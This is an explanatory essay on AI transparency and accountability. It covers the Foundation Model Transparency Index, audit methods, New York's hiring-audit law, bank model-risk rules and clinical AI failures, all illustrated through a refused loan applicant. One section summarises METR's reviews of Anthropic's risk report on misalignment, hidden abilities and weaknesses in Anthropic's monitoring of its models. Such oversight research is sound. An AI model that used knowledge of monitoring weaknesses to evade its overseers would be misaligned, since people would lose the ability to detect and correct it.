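Foundation models are large models that other companies adapt for their own products. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives the developers of these models one point for each of 100 kinds of information they adequately disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, reported that scores fell sharply.

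| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Source of information | Researchers' own search | Reports from the companies | Reports from seven companies; researchers' search for six |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored much higher, perhaps because business customers ask harder questions before they buy.

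The drop from 58 to 41 overstates how much companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) used revised indicators, several of them stricter, so the two averages are not directly comparable. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher. But some of the decline was real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not.

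Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Companies were also secretive about their training data and how people use their models.

The index measures openness about a company's practices, which is only loosely related to explainability. None of the 100 indicators covers whether someone affected by a model's output can have it explained, so a developer could score 100 and still be unable to tell a borrower why they were refused a loan. Only three indicators are listed under accountability, and they concern oversight bodies, whistleblower protection and commitments to governments.

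### Auditing from inside

A published figure can mislead even if nobody lied. For example, if a model's training data included the test questions, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. Somebody has to compare the test with the training data to find the overlap, because reading the documentation carefully isn't enough.

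A company's own auditors can do that before launch. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, most of them then at Google, set out a procedure in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). At the courier's bank it might work like this:

1. **Scoping:** The auditors establish what the credit model is for, which principles the bank has promised to follow, and whom the model could harm.
2. **Mapping:** They identify everyone involved and interview staff about how the work is really done.
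3. **Collecting artefacts:** They gather the model card, datasheet, contract and other records, and note what is missing.
4. **Testing:** They try to make the system fail, and rank the risks they find.
5. **Reflection:** They compare the results with the bank's principles and agree on repairs, or recommend abandoning the project.

Raji and colleagues borrow failure modes and effects analysis from safety-critical engineering to rank risks. In a common version, the team rates each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three ratings. The bank might rate a refusal based on an out-of-date debt at 7 × 4 × 9 = 252, and an application form that crashes at 4 × 6 × 1 = 24. The ratings are guesses, and their product has no natural unit. But the exercise would draw staff's attention to the unnoticed fault, when they would otherwise spend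 their time on the one that generates complaints.

Internal auditors can see code, data and draft decisions that the bank would not show outsiders, and they can act before anybody is refused a loan. But they work for the organisation they are judging, so a manager who dislikes their report can delay it or keep it secret, and the auditors may come to share the assumptions they should be questioning.

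### What an outside auditor needs

An outside auditor has more freedom to criticise but depends on others for access. Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that querying a model and reading its outputs is not enough. They want auditors to be able to inspect the model's internals, documentation, data and development process. An auditor could discover by querying the courier's model that it penalises short trading histories, but would need the bank's logs and evidence from applicants to find outdated debts.

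The number of cases also matters. If 2 per cent of refusals rest on a wrong entry, the chance that a random sample of *n* refusals contains at least one is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

For 20 refusals that is 33 per cent, and for 150 it is 95 per cent. A clean result from a small sample would therefore be weak evidence that the bank's data are sound, even if the auditor made no mistakes.

Auditors struggle to stay independent when the company under review chooses and pays them, because they may lose the client if they are too strict. A shared standard would help, since a written test leaves less room for leniency than a general impression. Financial auditors check accounts against detailed accounting rules, but AI auditors often have to choose their own criteria. A finding also achieves little unless somebody has to respond to it. An ombudsman could order the bank to reopen the courier's case, while a consultant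 could only recommend it.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when a law requires audits but has weak rules on these matters. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates who live in the city.

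The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 100 of 400 men and 60 of 300 women, the rates are 25 and 20 per cent and the women's ratio is 0.8. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex and race. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool. A tool that chose candidates at random would usually have ratios close to 1, because it would select from each group at about the same rate. The ratio also doesn't explain why the tool rejected a particular candidate.

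To test compliance with the law, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

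The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department in charge had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had relied largely on complaints, and had received two in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about these tools did not reach the right place. Complaints were also unlikely to work well because candidates who receive no notice don't know that a tool was used.

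Lawmakers could improve the law by requiring every large employer to file a statement, including those that claim an exemption. A missing statement would then be a violation that an inspector could spot. The courier's bank could do something similar by publishing a list of every system it uses to make decisions about customers and explaining why any of them has not been audited.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

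Some AI companies now invite outsiders to review a much broader kind of claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued, among other things, that its Claude models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. One of the argument's eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong and includes Claude's own review of the assessment. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, provided an outside review.

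Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because their conclusion depends on limited capabilities, it may not hold for the next model.

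The reviewers read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read all the public material could still have been too optimistic about it. The review corrected this without revealing the examples, which is probably the best argument for letting an outsider see confidential material.

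The arrangement was otherwise quite limited. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report. Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but they had no guarantee of either when they began.

METR got far more access for a second project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other AI developers. This time METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.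 In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks had been low but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

METR saw relatively little for its October review, and readers could see everything it wanted to publish. In November it had seen much more, but readers had to take more of its judgement on trust. That makes METR's independence more important, and *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it has too little. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and adds that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

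METR's record counts against the strongest version of the charge about independence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered an earlier report from February 2026, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, and METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public text. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared evaluators embedded in AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. In Bovens's terms, METR can question Anthropic and pass judgment, but any consequences depend on how customers, governments and Anthropic react.

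There is also no agreed standard for METR to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can yet "audit" claims about losing control of AI, because companies don't make standardised claims and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. She wants companies to publish the evidence, since the field can't develop standards while it relies on private judgement. Her argument is persuasive for evidence such as error rates in monitoring, where other researchers could check the reasoning. It is less persuasive for research methods that a competitor could copy, where Anthropic's reason for secrecy is strongest.

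### The limits of transparency

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question the use of transparency to hold algorithms to account and list ten of its limits, several of which apply directly to published documents. People can learn about a harm without having the power to make anyone stop it. Disclosure can also endanger people by revealing their private information. A company can hide an awkward fact among hundreds of pages of accurate material, and readers may see how a system works without understanding it. Documents go out of date as systems change. Transparency can also leave individuals to read everything and protect themselves.

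Ananny and Crawford also want people to examine the whole system of software, staff and institutions, because they think the problem often lies outside the algorithm. This fits the courier's case, since publishing the model would not have given her a way to submit her receipt.

One could reply that their criticism mostly concerns disclosure to the general public. Brännström and colleagues start from the questions of a person in a particular role, which avoids some of these problems. For example, an ombudsman who receives the record of one disputed refusal has the time to read it and the power to act. But the public may need to know that a problem is widespread before any institution takes it seriously.

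Writing a document can change a company's behaviour even if few people read it. A developer who must report results for self-employed applicants has to calculate them first. When the transparency index asked companies for reports in 2024, they published new information on an average of 16.6 of its 100 indicators, and some set up internal processes for collecting it. The decline in 2025 suggests that this effect can fade when co-operation is voluntary.

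Public audits have sometimes had larger effects. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that facial analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after all three companies had released new versions, and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group. The contrast suggests that being named mattered, although this was not a controlled experiment and the named companies might have improved anyway.

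Those companies had famous brands or wanted to sell to customers who read the news. The courier's supplier sells to a few dozen lenders, and most borrowers have never heard of it. A bad audit would put pressure on the supplier mainly if those lenders threatened to leave, so the bank has more influence over it than the public does. The bank could refuse to sign a contract that doesn't include separate results for self-employed applicants, a right to send in its own auditor, and a deadline for fixing what the auditor finds.

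## Assigning the work inside an organisation

The bank needs someone who can hold up the purchase until the supplier accepts those contract terms. It also needs people with time for the rest of the work, such as planting false debts in test files and storing old versions of the model. Organisations that sincerely endorse transparency and accountability often fail at this stage, because nobody has both the job of carrying out the principles and the power to stop a project that breaches them.

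### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

AI ethics borrowed many of its principles from medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that they work better in medicine because doctors have four things that AI developers lack:

1. A common aim, the patient's health, and a duty to put the patient's interests first.
2. A long professional history, with detailed norms of good conduct.
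3. Proven methods for turning principles into everyday rules, such as ethics committees.
4. Penalties for misconduct, which can include losing the licence to practise.

The penalties have changed most since 2019. Mittelstadt already made an exception for data protection law, and the AI Act adds fines for companies that breach its duties for high-risk systems. It will also require providers to set out which managers and staff are responsible for what. But these penalties apply to companies, and most individual developers still have no licence that could be revoked. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, can expel a member who breaks its code of ethics, but the expelled member can keep working. American engineering boards introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

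The parties still have no common aim. The courier wants a van, the bank wants to avoid defaults, and the supplier wants to sell software. EU law gives the courier rights against the bank but doesn't oblige it to put her interests first. British financial rules go somewhat further. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that where the UK's Consumer Duty applies, managers and other staff must "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". This duty is still weaker than a doctor's, because a lender may refuse a loan that would help the customer but probably lose the lender money.

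Professional norms are weaker in some industries than in others. Mittelstadt found the IEEE and ACM codes short and theoretical, and the newer IEEE standards have not yet given developers a shared professional culture. Banks have more guidance and experience to use, since American regulators issued detailed guidance on managing model risk in 2011 and large banks employ people whose main job is to challenge models that their colleagues want to use.

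Better methods would not entirely remove Mittelstadt's third problem. He argues that agreement on a principle does not justify the specific rules that people derive from it, so someone has to defend each step separately. Everyone at the bank might agree that applicants should be able to contest a refusal but disagree about whether officers should answer within five days or thirty, and software cannot settle that disagreement.

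Elizabeth Seger offers a partial reply in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022). She accepts that principles are a poor starting point for writing design rules, but values them for their influence on the culture in which developers work. This is plausible, although a cultural effect is hard to measure and a company could claim one without changing anything.

Mittelstadt proposes licensing the developers of high-risk systems, and wants AI ethics to focus more on organisations than on individuals. The courier's case supports the second proposal better. A licensed engineer might well have built the same network, since the bank's main failures were in its application form, its contract and its treatment of the loan officer.

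### Codes and tools

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether a code of ethics affects decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each requiring an ethical decision. They told some participants to consider the ACM code and compared their answers with a control group's. The instruction had no observable effect on their decisions.

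The participants made hypothetical decisions after seeing the code briefly, and a study of 168 people could miss a small effect. The experiment also didn't test a code that an employer enforces. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of professions more broadly, which found that having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour unless the organisation made it part of its culture and actively enforced it.

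Practical tools might help more than a code does. In *From What to How* (2019), Jessica Morley and colleagues collected more than 100 tools and methods for applying AI ethics and sorted them by five principles and seven stages of development. The tools were unevenly distributed, and many were for explaining models that had already been built. Most gave developers little help with using them. The courier's bank would have found plenty of ways to explain a score, but less help in deciding whether to buy the model.

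A later review by Glen Berman, Nitesh Goyal and Michael Madaio (2024) examined 37 publications that discussed evaluations of responsible AI tools. Most evaluations focused on whether the tools were easy to use, and much less on whether they changed the systems that developers built. A bank could therefore choose a well-reviewed tool and still have little evidence that it would help an applicant.

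### Incentives, authority and the supply chain

Interviews with practitioners suggest why tools are not enough. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues spoke to 26 of them, from 19 organisations, for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Many of their organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity. Responsibility was often unclear, and companies' performance measures did not reward preventing harm. An engineer at the courier's supplier who spent a month on a way to correct errors might get no credit for it in a performance review that counted only accuracy.

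*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with about two dozen technology workers, mainly people whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention when everyone else was preparing for a launch, and the benefits of their work were hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Because they had little formal authority, they had to persuade colleagues one at a time, and they took a personal risk when they objected to a product.

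David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus studied what happens when many teams contribute to one system. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), they interviewed 27 AI engineers about the questions in responsible AI guidelines. The engineers often thought these questions were outside their power, ability or responsibility. Someone who built a general component could say the customer was responsible for how it was used, while the customer could hold the builder responsible for its flaws.

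The courier's supplier and bank could both make this argument sincerely. If no contract or job description makes anyone responsible for checking old debts, each company can reasonably believe that the other does it.

All three interview studies relied on small groups of volunteers, and dissatisfied employees may have been especially willing to talk. The studies show how responsibility gets lost but not how often. The Bank of England's more recent *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), which covers three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025, suggests that the problem is not universal. Separate risk departments at these firms were cautious enough about AI that they might delay its deployment. Participants disagreed about whether this much caution was right.

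The Bank's account summarises what firms told a regulator, so it does not measure how often risk departments stop anything. But these departments can at least cause delays, which the ethics workers in the earlier interviews often could not. The difference probably comes more from decades of financial regulation than from any AI principle.

### Naming a senior manager

Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. When the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can penalise the manager personally if it shows that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The manager therefore has a reason to ask difficult questions before a launch.

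These questions extend to suppliers. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined the former chief information officer of TSB £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The PRA found that the officer had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly managed the supplier doing the work. A manager who accepted the credit model on the supplier's word would be taking a similar risk, although the TSB case did not concern AI.

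Most of the evidence that the regime works is indirect. In a PRA evaluation published in 2020, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour, but firms have a reason to give their regulator a favourable answer.

AI makes the regime harder to apply, partly because several managers may be involved in the same system. According to Addleshaw Goddard, one of the first questions a firm has to answer is which of them are responsible. At the courier's bank, the candidates might include the heads of lending, risk and technology.

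The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) reported that respondents to a consultation thought existing governance and rules, such as the Senior Managers Regime, were sufficient for AI. Sheldon Mills's report for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), *The Mills Review* (2026), found that no firm wanted to change the regime's model of accountability, but that many were working out how to comply as they automated more.

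The Mills Review describes five roles that people can have when working with AI. Operators use AI as a tool, collaborators plan and act with it, and consultants make the decision after the AI recommends one. Approvers authorise actions the AI has prepared, and observers only monitor the results. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* explains that the review considers the regime robust for the first three roles. When people only approve or observe, however, the regulator may be unable to identify who was responsible for an outcome.

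A bank can easily give a lending model more autonomy without choosing to. Officially, the model recommends and the loan officer decides, but an officer who confirms a refusal in eleven seconds is in effect just approving the model's decision.

Managers also want to know what counts as "reasonable steps". In January 2026 a parliamentary committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance on this by the end of the year (Freshfields, *From assistant to decision-maker*, 2026). In October the regulator issued examples of good and poor practice (FCA, *AI in financial services*, 2026). Rundle complains in an opinion article that they do little to clarify what the regulator expects (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). Until the FCA is more specific, a manager's best protection is a record of the questions they asked, the answers they received and what they changed as a result.

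### Canada's rules for models

Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), starts from the model instead of the manager. Its *Guideline E-23* (2025) explicitly covers AI and takes effect on 1 May 2027. The 2017 version was for deposit-taking institutions, while the new one applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, according to OSFI's accompanying letter.

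The guideline defines five main roles. A model owner coordinates the work, a developer designs the model and documents how it works, and a user relies on its results. A reviewer, who must be independent of the model's development, checks the data, the model's performance, and whether its outputs are explainable enough for their intended use. The reviewer then makes a recommendation to an approver, who decides whether the institution may use the model. The approver can accept known weaknesses if other safeguards compensate for them or if the people involved justify the decision.

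Institutions must also keep an inventory of their models. For each model that carries more than a negligible risk, the entry lists the version, owner, reviewer, approver, data sources, approved uses, known limitations and next review date. An investigator could use the inventory to find out who had approved the courier's model and whether they had considered self-employed applicants.

OSFI counts the input data as part of a model. This helps the courier because the model's owner couldn't dismiss an outdated debt as somebody else's problem. Staff overriding a model too often can also be a reason to retire it, so the bank would need to track how often its officers disagree with the score.

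The guideline has two gaps for someone in the courier's position. OSFI defines model risk mainly as financial, operational or reputational damage to the institution, with the effect on customers as one factor in a model's risk rating. Wrongly refusing a good borrower costs the bank a little interest and never appears in its default figures, so a team that monitored only losses would not notice the mistake. OSFI also lets a unit, rather than an individual, hold any of the roles. "Credit Analytics" could be the owner of record, and everyone in the department could assume a colleague was checking the data.

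The British and Canadian approaches would work better together. The British one names a person but may leave it unclear which systems that person oversees, while the Canadian one assigns roles for each model but doesn't require a name. Britain already has model-risk principles for banks, and the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the PRA discussed applying them to AI with 21 firms in October 2025. A bank could combine the two approaches by adding the responsible senior manager to every entry in its model inventory.

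Appointing someone to oversee compliance doesn't necessarily give them the power to block a model. The GDPR requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer. The officer reports to top management, and the organisation may not dismiss them for doing the job. They can warn the organisation that a model is unlawful, but the GDPR doesn't let them veto its use.

### Gaps in clinical AI

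Medicine is a test of Mittelstadt's argument, because doctors who use AI still have their profession's duties, history, methods and penalties. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) nevertheless finds an "accountability vacuum" in clinical AI. Laws exist, but hospitals and developers do not always assign or carry out the work of choosing, checking, monitoring and correcting the systems.

Agyei discusses four documented cases, and earlier research on two of them shows which tasks can go unassigned. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospitals that a patient may be developing a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it on more than 27,000 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, it missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis, despite generating alerts for 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients. A hospital that relied on the developer's results and assigned nobody to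 test the model on its own patients might not have found this out.

The other case is an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted how much patients would cost and treated this as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients had historically received less care for the same level of illness, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Checking whether it predicted costs accurately would not have revealed the problem, so somebody had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.

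In both failures, people who never met the patient had already made the important choices, and neither failure depended on a doctor forgetting professional ethics. Mittelstadt's four conditions therefore seem to help only when they apply to the people who design, buy and monitor a system.

Agyei proposes assigning responsibilities throughout a system's life, including investigating incidents, telling patients what happened and giving them a way to seek redress. The last two duties would fill a gap that OSFI's roles leave for bank customers. Agyei does not claim that the law already imposes all of these duties.

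### Why a reviewer is not enough

Many organisations respond to concerns about AI by adding a "human in the loop", a person who checks an output before it takes effect. Regulators increasingly doubt that this is enough. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board considered it more important to retain overall accountability.

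Firms have doubts too. In the late-2025 roundtables, several participants wanted to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do. AI agents can take many small steps in the time a person needs to read about one, and the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' concern that keeping a human in the loop may become harder as firms adopt them.

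These are mostly opinions from people who run or supervise financial firms, and firms would save money if they needed fewer reviewers. But a simple calculation supports them. If the courier's bank receives 100,000 applications a year and its model recommends refusing 30,000, officers who spend eleven seconds on each can confirm every refusal in about 92 hours. At ten minutes each, the work would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time officers. Unless the bank pays for those officers, the human review it promises will in effect be an eleven-second confirmation.

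Freshfields reports that the Mills Review considers human review effective only when reviewers have the right information and can question the AI's output. The Review expects firms to decide which decisions need a person's approval, what that person should see and how to record a challenge. Riskier and less reversible decisions should get closer review. The bank could therefore have its officers focus on refusals that are close to the cut-off or depend on a single debt. The courier's application would meet both criteria.

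### Who may stop what

The bank can adapt the Canadian roles to its loan system and add the missing ones. Each role needs a named holder and a deputy, and each holder needs the power to stop a particular decision.

| Role | Main work | What this person may block |
|---|---|---|
| Senior manager for lending | Answers to the regulator for the whole process, including the supplier and the officers' workload | Any further use of the model |
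| Purchasing lead | Negotiates version numbers, reruns, audit access and separate results for self-employed people | Signing the contract |
| Supplier's release manager | Tests and documents each version | Releasing a version that fails the agreed tests |
| Model owner | Keeps the specification, inventory and log, and watches for recurring data errors | A new version or cut-off without the records needed to rerun cases |
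| Independent reviewer | Tests the model and the refusal letters | The launch, until someone fixes the faults or the approver overrules the reviewer in writing |
| Approver: chair of the credit committee | Presents the reasons for the cut-off and any known weaknesses to the committee | Using the model for a group it scores badly |
| Loan officer | Checks the deciding factors and asks applicants for evidence | An individual refusal |
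| Corrections officer | Accepts receipts, reruns the model and informs the credit bureau | Closing a disputed case before the rerun |

This gives the reviewer more power than OSFI does, because under OSFI the reviewer only makes a recommendation. The approver can still overrule the reviewer, which prevents one cautious person from stopping the bank's lending indefinitely. But the approver has to sign a written reason that an ombudsman could later read.

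In the courier's case, the loan officer could delay the refusal and phone her about the debt, and the corrections officer would then rerun the model. If twelve other applicants had similar problems with debts reported by the same lender, the model owner would be the person to notice. The owner could ask the senior manager to stop using that lender's entries until the lender had corrected them.

Blocking a decision can also harm the applicant. A courier whose van has broken down may lose work during a long review, so each hold needs a deadline and someone to take over if the person responsible for it is away. The bank should also require a second signature before an officer refuses someone whom the model would approve, because officers who can overrule a score alone could reintroduce their own prejudice.

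### Signs of an assignment on paper

An inspector could start by calling the people named in the inventory. If the model owner left in a reorganisation six months ago, or learns of the role from the inspector's call, nobody has been doing the work. The inspector could then ask each person how they would stop a decision and how long it would take. A reviewer who needs permission from the head of lending to delay a launch doesn't have the power listed for them in the table.

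A reviewer who has never blocked a model is harder to judge, because the models may all have been good. The inspector can test the reviewer by submitting a model with a planted fault. The bank can test loan officers by planting errors in their files and comparing the number of overrides with the number of errors. If 20 of 1,000 files contained a false debt that should have reversed the result, only three overrides would be alarming.

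Pay and targets are often a better guide than job descriptions to how people will review decisions. An officer who must complete 200 cases in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, even if the bank's policy calls for careful review. An independent reviewer whose bonus depends on launching products on time has a financial reason to approve them, which weakens that independence.

The inspector should also compare the bank's contract with the supplier's own procedures. If the bank lists "input checks" as the supplier's task and the supplier lists them as the bank's, both documents look complete but nobody checks the inputs. The inspector should also look for repeated renewals of temporary exceptions, because an approver who accepts a weakness for three months and renews the exception four times has in practice accepted the weakness permanently.

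After a complaint, the inspector can check what the bank changed. If it sent the loan officer on a training course but left the form, the targets and the contract alone, the officer has probably become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, and the next applicant with an outdated debt will face the same process.
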